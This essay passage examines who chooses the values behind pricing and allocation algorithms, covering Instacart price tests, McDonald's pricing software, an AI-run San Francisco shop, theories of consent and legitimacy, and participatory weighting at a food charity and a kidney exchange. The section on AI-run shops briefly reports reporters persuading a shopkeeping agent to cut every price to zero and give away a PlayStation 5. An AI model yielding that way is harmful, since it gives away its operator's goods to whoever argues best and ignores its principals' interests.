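| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' wellbeing | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

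In six of the seven, fewer people objected to the experiment than to the two policies added together, and in the other the numbers are almost equal. But the sum sets the bar too high, because it double-counts anyone who would object to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new participants to rate both, and used the correlation between the two ratings to estimate how each of the original participants would have rated the worse policy. Those estimates averaged 3.44 and the ratings of the experiments averaged 3.48, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. Meyer and colleagues disputed the suggestion that their original analysis had been wrong.

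The dessert explanation works less well for the hospital director, or for a scenario in which a doctor prescribes one of two approved blood-pressure drugs. Participants knew the drugs only as A and B and had no reason to prefer either, yet they still rated a random comparison as less appropriate than prescribing one of them. Dietvorst and colleagues reply that the scenarios differed in more than whether an experiment was run. They argue that the doctor who runs a trial seems unsure how to treat his patients and may be breaking the law, and that the director gives no reason for withholding a reminder that could save lives.

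Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, tested the two explanations by having the same people judge both the policies and the experiment. Participants often disapproved of an experiment while approving of every policy it compared. This result answers the statistical objection but not the complaint that the stories about experiments reveal extra information.

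Later work hasn't settled how general the effect is. In 2023 Nina Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but found mixed evidence in six modified versions and concluded that the aversion was neither robust nor generalisable. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the modified versions changed many things at once. Participants had to rate several hospitals on six measures each, for example, and may have stopped paying attention. It seems that some people dislike some experiments in themselves, especially in medicine, and that many other objections are to the policies being compared.

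### Why a price test is different

Meyer and colleagues argue that if neither of two policies is objectionable or clearly better, testing them is no worse than imposing one untested. A manager who introduces a new policy by guesswork is also experimenting on people, but without a comparison group, so she may never discover that she guessed wrong. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that when a programme's effects were uncertain, Norwegian government agencies found it easier to introduce it on a large scale than to introduce it gradually and study the results.

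This is a strong argument for testing how an app matches riders with drivers, because nobody may know which method will get people home sooner. It is weaker for prices, because a shopper is clearly better off paying $3.99 for eggs than $4.79. The uncertainty is about which price is better for the seller, so shoppers in the higher-priced group pay 80 cents more to help the seller find out.

The retailer can reply that without a test it might have charged everyone $4.79. In that case, the test spares some shoppers the higher price and may show that a lower price would bring in more money. This is a reasonable defence of the test's effect on shoppers as a group, but it doesn't explain why one shopper should pay 80 cents more than another for the same eggs. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes a similar problem in trials that gave money to some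 poor households and not to others. In Kenya and South Africa, some of those left out thought the random division was unfair, although it had taken nothing from them.

How much people could lose should matter too. Eighty cents on a box of eggs is a small loss for most people, but a test that cuts a driver's pay for a month could leave him short of rent. A company can limit such losses by capping how much anyone may lose and ending the test early if one group is doing badly. It can also tell people what it learned. The price tests gave retailers information about their customers, but the customers didn't get the results. Instacart declined to say how many people the tests might have affected, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), so a shopper still can't find out whether she paid more than her neighbours.

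## Who sets the values, and by what right

Shoppers had no part in choosing Instacart's test prices. Even inside a company, it can be hard to say who chose a system's values, because executives, product teams, engineers and vendors each choose some of them.

Samir Passi and Solon Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The team was working for a company that finds potential car buyers with poor credit and passes their details to dealers as leads. The company wanted better leads but had no simple measure of a good one, and the team ended up predicting people's credit scores. Passi and Barocas found that staff kept renegotiating the problem as they learned what they could do with the data, and rarely discussed it in moral terms.

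Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who build machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Some teams had learned of serious unfairness in their products only when customers complained. The people who set a product's values may therefore know little about the effects of their choices.

### Headquarters and franchisees

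More is known about how McDonald's sets prices, thanks to IT Brief's *Inside McDonald's push to have AI price your Big Mac* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on nine insiders and screenshots of the company's pricing software. The software analyses millions of daily transactions and recommends what McDonald's calls "the optimal price" for each item at each of its nearly 14,000 American restaurants. One franchisee's screen listed the restaurant as showing "MEDIUM SENSITIVITY to Price", based partly on "customer willingness to pay in your area". In Fresno, California, two company-run restaurants two miles apart charged $5.69 and $6.89 for a Big Mac, though Reuters couldn't confirm that the software caused the difference.

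McDonald's franchisees may set their own prices, and the company calls its pricing software "a tool, not a mandate". But five owners told Reuters that the company had pressured them to use it. McDonald's also records how far franchisees depart from the software's recommendations, and since January 2026 its standards have required them to be "constructively engaging" with an approved pricing consultant and tools. Owners who want to stay on good terms with the company may find the recommendations hard to ignore.

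The pressure matters because headquarters and the franchisee want different prices. Headquarters takes a percentage of each restaurant's revenue, whatever its profit. Suppose a restaurant sells 1,000 − 100p burgers a day at a price of p dollars. The franchisee spends $3 making each burger and pays headquarters a quarter of the revenue.

| | Best price for headquarters | Best price for the franchisee |
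|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 | $7 |
| Burgers sold | 500 | 300 |
| Headquarters' income | $625 | $525 |
| Franchisee's profit | $375 | $675 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,250 | $450 |

Each price is optimal for somebody. In this example, headquarters' interests are closer to the customers' than the franchisee's are. Something similar may be happening at McDonald's. Some franchisees told Reuters that the software recommended large price increases during and after the pandemic but has recently recommended smaller increases and some cuts, which has caused friction with headquarters.

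*Reinventing the McRipoff* (2026), by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, quotes a McDonald's executive telling investors in 2023 that the company's tools let it "price at a level that the consumer will accept". It also quotes McDonald's telling the public that "AI does not set the price of a Big Mac". Both statements could be true, because a franchisee approves the final price, but only after the software has recommended one as optimal.

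Legal limits often concern how companies arrive at a price rather than whether the price is fair. ABC News' *McDonald's sued over AI tool that recommends prices to US franchisees* (2026) reports a federal lawsuit alleging that the software breaks antitrust law by sharing nonpublic data with competing franchisees. The court could uphold that claim without deciding whether $6.89 is a fair price for a Big Mac.

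Software can also take choices away from staff. At the thrift-store chain Savers Value Village, employees used to grade each garment by condition and quality, and the grade determined the price. *Thrift Store Chain Starts Using AI to Price Items* (Novak, 2026) reports that dozens of the chain's 375 stores now use an AI platform to help set prices, and that the company denies using it for dynamic or surveillance pricing. A clerk might once have marked down a child's winter coat out of kindness, but the software will do so only if someone at head office has thought of it.

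### When a language model sets the price

Some firms give these decisions to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and carry out tasks. The choices of the model's developer then also affect the result. Lazar explains that AI companies have a model compare possible answers against written principles, then train it to produce the preferred ones. The first set of principles for Claude, Anthropic's model, included parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, with no order of priority. This method leaves much of the weighing of principles to the model, so a shopkeeper who uses it adopts a balance that nobody exactly chose.

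In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, as an experiment. According to Blooloop, the company let Luna, a software agent, decide the shop's products, prices, opening hours and decor. Luna runs on Claude. According to Luna's answers in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, a tungsten cube cost the shop $162 and sold for $225, a 28 percent margin. The target margin for the whole store was in the mid-30s, high enough to cover rent and wages but low enough for the goods to "feel accessible". These answers are generated text, so they may not describe how the software set its prices.

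Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs describes its shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". But answers from Luna, its AI store manager, mention a board that approves major decisions and a board member who complained that Luna was too cautious about prices. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself. People at Andon Labs could have overruled Luna on both the prices and the dismissal, so the company is still responsible for them.

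Customers can influence an agent like this directly. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes an earlier shopkeeping agent that reporters persuaded to cut every price to zero and give away a PlayStation 5. An agent this easy to persuade allocates goods to the people who argue best. Andon Market itself has had little chance to get customer feedback on its prices. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report that found no customers and heavy losses.

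*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models share out work among 12 smaller language models of varying ability. In each of 63 runs, the model in charge assigned 50 questions one at a time and could see recent results. Each assignment counted as a job, so a recipient that got more questions was considered better off.

The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers relative to their cost, and equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if two workers get five jobs each, and 0.7 if one gets eight and the other two. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by equality.

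| Who or what assigned the work | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose the recipient with the fewest jobs | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

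Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean strongly towards utilitarianism, meaning that they put total output ahead of equality. All 20 models did produce less equality and more efficiency than random choice. But the most efficient model scored only 69.46 for efficiency, far below the simple rule's 122.19, so the models weren't very good at maximizing output. Random choice had a higher overall score than 15 of the 20 models. Some models, including GPT-5, seem to have relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their results.

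The models' priorities also changed easily. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equality, or threatening penalties for inequality, raised the equality score of ten models by 0.08 on average but usually reduced efficiency. A firm that asks for shorter answers to save money could therefore change who gets work without meaning to.

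The benchmark has a value judgement of its own, because multiplying the two measures treats a given percentage change in either as equally important. It also used 2025 models and recipients that couldn't be harmed. Newer models may divide work differently, especially when the recipients are people.

### What owners may decide

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the owners' claim to choose, in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that a manager works for the owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. One of his examples is a manager who holds down a price to help fight inflation, though raising it would be better for the company. In Friedman's view, this manager is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the money, which is a job for elected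 officials. By the same reasoning, an engineer who quietly programs cheaper rides for poor districts would also be taxing the owners.

Friedman is right that an engineer's conscience doesn't obviously give her authority over other people's money. But his exception for ethical custom could be large. If most people think it unfair to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, a shop that does so may be breaking such a custom. Deferring to owners also can't settle the dispute at McDonald's, where headquarters and the franchisee both own businesses and want different prices.

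The philosopher Joseph Heath also thinks firms may pursue profit. He argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society should allow this because competition normally turns the pursuit of profit into efficient results. Firms therefore shouldn't make money from market failures, for example by exploiting customers' ignorance or pushing costs onto outsiders.

Heath's theory gives a clear reason to object when a pharmacy charges a man more because he can't reach another one, or when a company hides information that would help drivers choose between apps. It offers less guidance on unequal incomes. Selling the only free car to Ben for $50 could be efficient even though Ana would benefit three times as much. Heath leaves such inequality mainly to taxes and public services.

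His theory can also be very demanding. Under one of his rules, firms must treat prices as given by the market, but most pricing software exists to find out how far a firm can raise them. If each firm judges for itself whether it is exploiting a market failure, customers and workers have to trust its judgement.

### Does buying something count as consent?

A company can claim that its customers accept its values by continuing to buy, and for many purchases this is reasonable. Someone who sees a coffee for $6, knows that the café next door charges $4 and buys it anyway has little to complain about.

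In 2023, George Michell, a McDonald's franchisee in Connecticut, sold a Big Mac meal beside a state turnpike for about $18. IT Brief reports that the price caused widespread outrage, but that Michell said in a court filing that it "caused no loss of sales". He also says that McDonald's software suggested the price. Reuters couldn't establish whether it did, and the company disputes his lawsuit. If sales did hold up, it seems more likely that hungry drivers had few other places to eat than that they endorsed the price. They could read the menu, so they agreed to pay $18, but buying the meal didn't mean they thought the price was fair.

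People can't consent to a pricing rule that is hidden from them, even if they agree to the transaction. A customer in Fresno can see from the menu that a Big Mac costs $6.89, but not that it costs $5.69 two miles away. An Uber driver in London can accept £12 for a trip without knowing that the rider paid £24.

The harder it is to leave an app, the less someone's staying shows that they accept its rules. Suppose a driver with an excellent rating would have to build a new one on a rival app, and would earn £30 a week less for the first twelve weeks. Leaving would cost her £360, so if she plans to drive for another year, her current company can cut her pay by nearly £7 a week before it is worth her while to leave. If she stays, that shows only that the cut costs her less than leaving would. A rider with two apps on her phone can switch in seconds, so her continued use is better evidence that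 she doesn't much mind the rules.

In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume made a similar point about governments. A man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by choosing not to jump into the sea. Lazar thinks people won't give up platforms because the benefits are too great. Their staying shows that they value the services, but the size of the benefits also makes the terms hard to refuse. Lazar does accept that people who could resist a governing power and choose not to are endorsing it at least minimally.

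### What competition can discipline

Competition could make up for weak consent if companies with bad values lost business. It does restrain prices that customers can see. McDonald's told investors that its pricing engine was important to a bet on affordability, and that franchisees recognise the need for cheap items to attract people on low incomes. A company that wants poor customers' business has a reason to lower its prices for them, whether or not it cares about them.

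Some bad values can also put a business at a competitive disadvantage. An employer who turns away good workers out of prejudice has to pay more or accept worse ones, and a less prejudiced rival can hire the rejected workers.

Competition restrains a pricing practice only if customers notice it and care enough to change their behaviour. Wendy's faced heavy criticism in 2024 after its chief executive announced a plan to test "dynamic pricing". The company told Reuters that people had misunderstood its comments and that it had not introduced the system. But competition did little to restrain Instacart's price tests while shoppers didn't know about them.

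Competition can also drive out good values. Suppose a ride-hailing company reserves some cars for people travelling to hospital, which adds 50 cents to every other fare. Many riders approve, but each knows that her own 50 cents will make almost no difference to whether a patient gets a car. She may book with a cheaper competitor tonight and still vote for a law that requires every company to reserve cars. Her booking shows what she wants for herself, not which rule she wants everyone to follow.

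### Reasons that everyone could accept

Some philosophers think rules imposed on people should rest on reasons that all reasonable members of society could accept, an idea they call public reason. John Rawls applied it to the basic principles behind a state's laws. A law that rests on one religion's doctrine fails this standard because people outside that religion have no reason to accept it. People can still disagree about whether a law that meets the standard is the best one.

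Some versions of the idea extend to private companies. Under these, a ride-hailing company could defend sending the nearest car by saying that this shortens waits, a reason a rider can understand even if the car goes to someone else. It couldn't defend giving priority to members of its founder's church. Citing the model's high score wouldn't be enough either, because the company would still have to explain why the score should matter.

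This would be too much to ask of an ordinary shop. A religious bookshop may give clergy a discount, and a baker may charge more for her favourite cakes. Neither should have to convince everyone that its prices are justified, because people who dislike them can shop elsewhere, whereas they can't opt out of a law. The demand for public reasons should therefore be stronger the more important the thing a company controls and the harder it is to do without. McDonald's probably owes a customer a clear price and little more. It owes franchisees a better explanation, because they have put money into their restaurants and can't easily leave.

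Even if laws already have to meet this standard, a company that obeys them may still fall short of it, because legislators can't foresee every way a system will treat people. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied caused a problem that its manufacturer seems not to have noticed. A company that has to state the purpose of its system and the reason for each proxy may notice such a problem sooner.

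Public reason can exclude a rule that rests only on the teachings of the founder's church, but it leaves many other rules open. A queue, a lottery and an auction can each be defended with reasons that reasonable people understand, and so can equal prices and equal access. Somebody still has to choose which of these the company uses.

### When a company governs people

Elizabeth Anderson, whose letters Steinberg adapted, argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers often govern their workers. She calls a government private when the people it governs have no standing to ask it to justify its decisions. Many employers give orders, punish disobedience and sometimes regulate what workers do outside work, while most workers have no say. Anderson accepts that companies need managers but thinks workers should have enforceable rights and a voice in how managers use their power.

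Anderson compares the usual reply, that workers can resign, to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is unfair to a café owner whose staff could find similar jobs next week, but fairer to an employer whose workers would lose their income or health insurance by quitting, or would find much the same rules everywhere else.

Ride-hailing drivers fit this description in some ways. They choose when to log in, but the company decides which trips they see and what each one pays. Anderson's account applies less well to customers, since McDonald's can't order anyone to buy a Big Mac.

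Lazar thinks that theories of authority, including Anderson's, focus too much on orders backed by threats. Software can govern people without giving orders, by determining what they can do. Uber uses both methods to stop drivers from learning what riders paid. It forbids drivers to ask passengers, a rule they can break, and it has removed the fares from their earnings reports, which they can't reverse by disobeying.

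Power exercised through a pricing algorithm lacks two safeguards that laws usually have. A law has to be public, because people can't follow it otherwise, and people who think it unjust can openly break it and invite others to join them. A pricing formula works just as well if nobody knows what it is, and drivers can't defy it in the same way, because although they can refuse a bad offer, they can't accept a better one that the app never shows them.

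Lazar thinks such power is needed, since somebody has to govern how people treat one another on a platform. He argues that the authority to do so must come from the community it governs, through democratic procedures. One of his reasons is that anyone who settles disputes will sometimes get it wrong, and people have a weaker complaint about an honest mistake if they authorised the person who made it.

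It is hard to say who belongs to that community. A ride-hailing company's rules affect its riders, its drivers and bus passengers stuck in the traffic. Even if the community authorised the rules, the result might not be fair. In the Chinese study, surge pricing raised part-timers' earnings and lowered full-timers'. If the drivers had voted according to their earnings, the more numerous part-timers would easily have outvoted the full-timers, who depended most on the work.

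### Wrong values or no standing

People who object to a system may think that its values are wrong, that the company had no right to impose them, or both. Whether a company or legislature has the right to make a rule is a separate question from whether the rule is good.

| Case | Are the values wrong? | Did the decision-maker have standing? |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's headquarters presses franchisees to cut prices | Customers benefit, so they have little to complain about | Franchisees can object that pricing was their decision |
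| A hospital selects patients for extra care by predicted cost | Yes, if it passes over sick people with low bills | Probably, since a hospital has to choose somehow |
| Uber replaces drivers' fixed share of the fare | Drivers can object that most of those in the audit earned less | Drivers can object that they had no say in a rule governing their income |
| A legislature allows too small a gap between two groups' prices | Yes, if the seller stops serving the poorer group | Yes, if voters elected it fairly |

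The two complaints call for different evidence and different remedies. If the hospital's values are wrong, it can predict illness instead of cost and keep the same people in charge. If a company has no right to set drivers' pay on its own, a better formula won't be enough, because drivers would still have no say in the next one.

Companies often answer complaints about their right to set values with evidence about the values themselves. Uber, for example, says that its average weekly share of fares has been stable. Even if that settled the question of money, it wouldn't explain why Uber could replace the old rule without the drivers' agreement. Castillo found that riders at every income level gain from surge pricing, which is good evidence about its effects but doesn't show who should decide whether a city has it. Lazar makes the same criticism of companies that advertise how well their models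 are aligned with human values. At best, their evidence shows that the models behave well, not that the companies had the right to choose the values for everybody else.

Critics can wrongly assume that a price is unfair because customers had no vote on it. Nobody voted on the price of a Big Mac, but a vote wouldn't determine whether that price is fair. If the shop has the right to set the price, customers can still complain about the price, but not about being left out of the decision.

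Standing to set values matters most when reasonable people disagree about them and those affected can't easily leave. It matters less when the answer is obvious and time is short. Lazar accepts that in a grave emergency, unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve something important enough to justify using it. Uber didn't need a vote to stop surge pricing during the Sydney siege, but it had time to consult its UK drivers before changing how it paid them.

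## Letting affected people choose the weights

Uber would have learned little about what its UK drivers wanted the new pay system to reward if it had only asked them to vote yes or no on it. Computer scientists have developed a more detailed way to consult people. An organisation shows each participant pairs of cases, such as two drivers who could take the same trip, and asks which driver should get it. Software then finds the weights that best predict that person's answers. When a real case comes up, the software uses each participant's weights to rank the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

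Suppose a charity has one carload of food and three places to send it. Each participant's model gives a place points for the poverty rate in its area and subtracts points for every minute of driving.

| Participant's model | Shelter (40% poverty, 30 minutes) | Pantry (30% poverty, 15 minutes) | After-school club (10% poverty, 5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member: poverty − 3 × minutes | −50 | −15 | −5 |
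| Volunteer: 2 × poverty − minutes | 50 | 45 | 15 |
| Donor: poverty − minutes | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Borda points | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The last row uses the Borda count, which here gives 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last. Each destination is somebody's favourite, but the pantry wins because nobody ranks it last.

### A food charity in Pittsburgh

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit et al., 2019) used this procedure with 412 Food Rescue, whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to shelters, pantries and other non-profits. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to choose organisations they had used recently, and 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations.

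The researchers spent a year building a new allocation system with the three staff members who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since their last delivery.

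The fifteen participants who stayed to the end also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose between those rules and the models fitted to their answers. Ten chose the fitted model. One of the other five kept his own rule because he thought policy should come from principles rather than individual cases, even though his rule predicted 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 percent. The way an organisation asks people about their values can change their answers. One staff member found that she favoured poor areas when she wrote rules but short drives when she compared pairs.

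Nearly everyone thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Because there were only three staff members, each of their models counted about five times as much as a recipient's. For each donation, the software suggests twelve organisations and shows how each group ranked them, and a dispatcher makes the final choice.

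Lee and colleagues tested the participants' algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018.

| Measure | Human dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
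| Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality) | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The algorithm sent food to poorer areas without making volunteers drive further. But the researchers compared it only with the dispatchers and with random choice, not with software that the staff had designed alone. Much of the improvement may have come from using software at all, since a program can consider all 380 eligible recipients while a busy dispatcher remembers a few. The test also couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips. The main evidence in favor of participation itself is that the people involved trusted the result and thought it fair.

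### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who would give them one but isn't a match. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that give the most patients a transplant. Several sets of swaps often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public judgements to choose between them.

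The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics a kidney policy should consider, and kept the three most popular categories: age, health habits and general health. Then 289 online workers, paid a dollar each, compared every pair of eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The survey took seven minutes on average.

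The researchers pooled the answers and gave each type of patient a score p, chosen so that

chance of preferring patient i to patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. By the formula, about 81 percent of people would choose the first patient over the second. The first score is about four times the second, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. No one had compared saving two patients with saving three, either. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties, so that favouring one patient would never reduce the number of transplants in a round.

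Even so, the tie-breaks made a large difference in simulations of five years of matching. Both the ordinary algorithm and the new one matched about 61.7 percent of pairs. The ordinary one matched every type of patient at roughly that rate, whereas the new one matched the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as the lowest, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient. Low-ranked patients in easier-to-match pairs were matched almost as often as under the ordinary algorithm.

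Only the order of the scores mattered much. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, the results barely changed. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and don't recommend using its weights. They think a real exchange should involve patients, donors and hospital staff. They also think experts should inform the people making these judgements about, for example, the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission.

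### How much authority a quick answer deserves

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six questions across sessions, changing the order of the details. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer to the easy questions at least 99 percent of the time. On questions that divided the group, participants in the two studies changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time.

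If someone answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin, about 41 percent of their answers would differ from their more common one, so the participants' choices were far from random. But they were least consistent on the questions they found hardest, which are the ones where an organisation most needs guidance. Averaging over many people cancels out some of this inconsistency, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Asking on several days and letting participants correct their models, as the food charity's participants could, seems a sensible precaution.

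Another possibility is that choosing between patients is the wrong task. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that this task confuses what people want a system to achieve with how to achieve it. They instead asked participants to compare overall results, including deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant and equity. They asked each person about 40 questions, combined the answers into one set of weights, and used software to search for the policy that scored best under those weights. A ride-hailing company could similarly ask people whether they would accept a longer average wait to avoid very long ones, instead of asking them to choose between two riders.

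Under the participants' weights, current US heart allocation policy achieves 66 percent of the best result possible with hindsight, and the new policy achieves 95 percent. The new policy has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers designed it to serve those weights. But it also beat the current policy on nearly every individual objective, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on whose weights one accepts. Stakeholders' comparisons, gathered with the older method, have already informed the scoring system that the United States now uses to allocate lungs.

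### Who takes part, and what they can choose

From 2011, San Francisco parents could rank as many of the city's public schools as they liked, but the school assignment system still disappointed many families. An algorithm matched children to schools, giving priority at oversubscribed elementary schools to siblings of current pupils and then to children from areas with the lowest test scores. The method was strategyproof, meaning that no family could get a better place by misreporting its preferences. In December 2018 the school board voted to replace the system after finding that segregation had increased since it was introduced.

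In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi studied what had gone wrong, using interviews with 13 parents, online discussions and 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

| | Families with priority because of their area | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Schools ranked, on average | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third-graders meeting English standards at the school they joined, on average | 45.0% | 57.2% |

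If the goal was to give disadvantaged families their first choice, the priority worked very well. It also helped them reach schools with better scores than those in their own neighbourhoods, where the average was 31.6 percent, but they still ended up in lower-scoring schools than everyone else.

The design assumed that families could compare 72 elementary programmes and get a child to any of them. One parent said that touring schools was like a full-time job. A counsellor suggested a school to another parent, who had no car and a child with special needs, but it was three blocks uphill and the family couldn't use it. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Some tried to game it, though they got contradictory advice from other parents. Families' preferences were also divided by race and income, so an algorithm that satisfied those preferences couldn't produce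 mixed schools.

Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they heard from too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families to fully explain these choices. Some parents may have wanted a nearby school, or one with more pupils from a similar background, and for them a lower test score needn't mean the system failed. Others probably listed the best school they could reach. A survey of drivers could have the same problem. A driver who needs rent money tonight may prefer a quick £10 trip to a steadier weekly income. Fitting the weights to her answer would treat her lack of money as one of her values.

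People who aren't invited have even less influence. At 412 Food Rescue, the people who ate the food had no vote. The researchers thought these people knew too little about how the food reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so eight staff members of recipient organisations spoke on their behalf, including one from an animal shelter. All but one of the participants were white, and everyone who answered questions about education had been to college.

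### What a voting rule gives up

Even if everyone affected took part, the result would depend on how the organisation combined their views. Suppose three models rank the shelter first, the pantry second and the club last, while two rank the pantry first, the club second and the shelter last. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for each first place and one for each second, the pantry beats the shelter by 7 points to 6. If the club is closed that afternoon and drops out of the rankings, the shelter wins by 3 to 2, although every model still ranks the shelter and the pantry in the same order as before.

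The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can remove this problem without creating another. With three or more options, if a rule always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third option affect the order of two others, it must follow one person's ranking, whatever the others prefer.

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Suppose ten drivers vote between two ways of sharing out trips. Compared with a coin toss between the two, method A would make nine drivers better off by 1 unit each and the tenth worse off by 20, and method B would do the reverse. A would win nine votes to one, even though it would leave the group 11 units worse off than the coin toss and B would leave it 11 units better off.

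Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a way to calculate such losses and limit them. They assume that each person's preferences can be written as a list of weights, θ, on features of the system's decisions. A second list, ψ, summarises what the system does across all the cases it will meet. They call this its impact. Person n's welfare, measured against random decisions, is then

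Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

which means multiplying each weight by the matching entry in ψ and adding up the results. Designers can therefore compare systems by their effects on people instead of their internal settings, and finding the impact with the highest total welfare becomes a standard mathematical problem.

They can also add a floor, such as a rule that nobody may do worse than under random decisions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best system with floors is also the best system for a different set of welfare weights, in which only people whose floors keep them from doing worse count for more than before. The extra weight is the floor's multiplier, the same quantity that measured the loss from tightening the fare cap.

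In a test using 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, maximising total welfare left some of them worse off than random decisions would have. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because protecting a few people greatly reduced welfare for the rest.

The paper also considers whether participants have a reason to lie. Lee and colleagues thought this unlikely at the food charity, because each person's model affects many decisions that nobody can predict. That is plausible for a volunteer, but a full-time driver could safely exaggerate how much long hours should count, since she would benefit almost every time. One way to remove the incentive is to pick a participant at random for each case and follow her preferences. Among the ten drivers, random selection would choose method A nine times out of ten and leave the group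 8.8 units worse off on average than the coin toss.

The losses were smaller with real answers. Following a random participant lost 31.0 percent of the best achievable total welfare in the food charity's data and 15.7 percent in data from a kidney survey. In both cases, people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but differed over how much.

These figures depend on how well the model measures strength of feeling. It treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences, so a decisive person may count for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much. The kidney figure also measures how satisfied the survey's respondents would be, so a floor based on that data would protect their opinions about who should get a kidney rather than patients' chances of getting one. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and floors.

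### Would a company do this?

An organisation uses fewer resources when it designs an algorithm by itself, and Lee and colleagues think this can be appropriate when there is a legitimate measure of success. They see more reason to involve affected people when the organisation doesn't know how to balance its goals or depends on their goodwill. Both were true of 412 Food Rescue, whose volunteers could stop driving at any time. Eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, and the staff learned that they had overestimated how much some volunteers minded long drives.

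A ride-hailing company also depends on people who can leave, so it might gain from letting drivers decide whether a driver who has waited an hour should get a trip ahead of one who is two minutes closer. This would cost the company little if riders' waits stayed short. It has much less reason to let drivers set its take rate, because every extra pound for them comes out of the company's share. Fares would also be hard to settle by vote, because riders would presumably favour low fares and drivers high pay, and the result would depend mostly on how many votes each group had.

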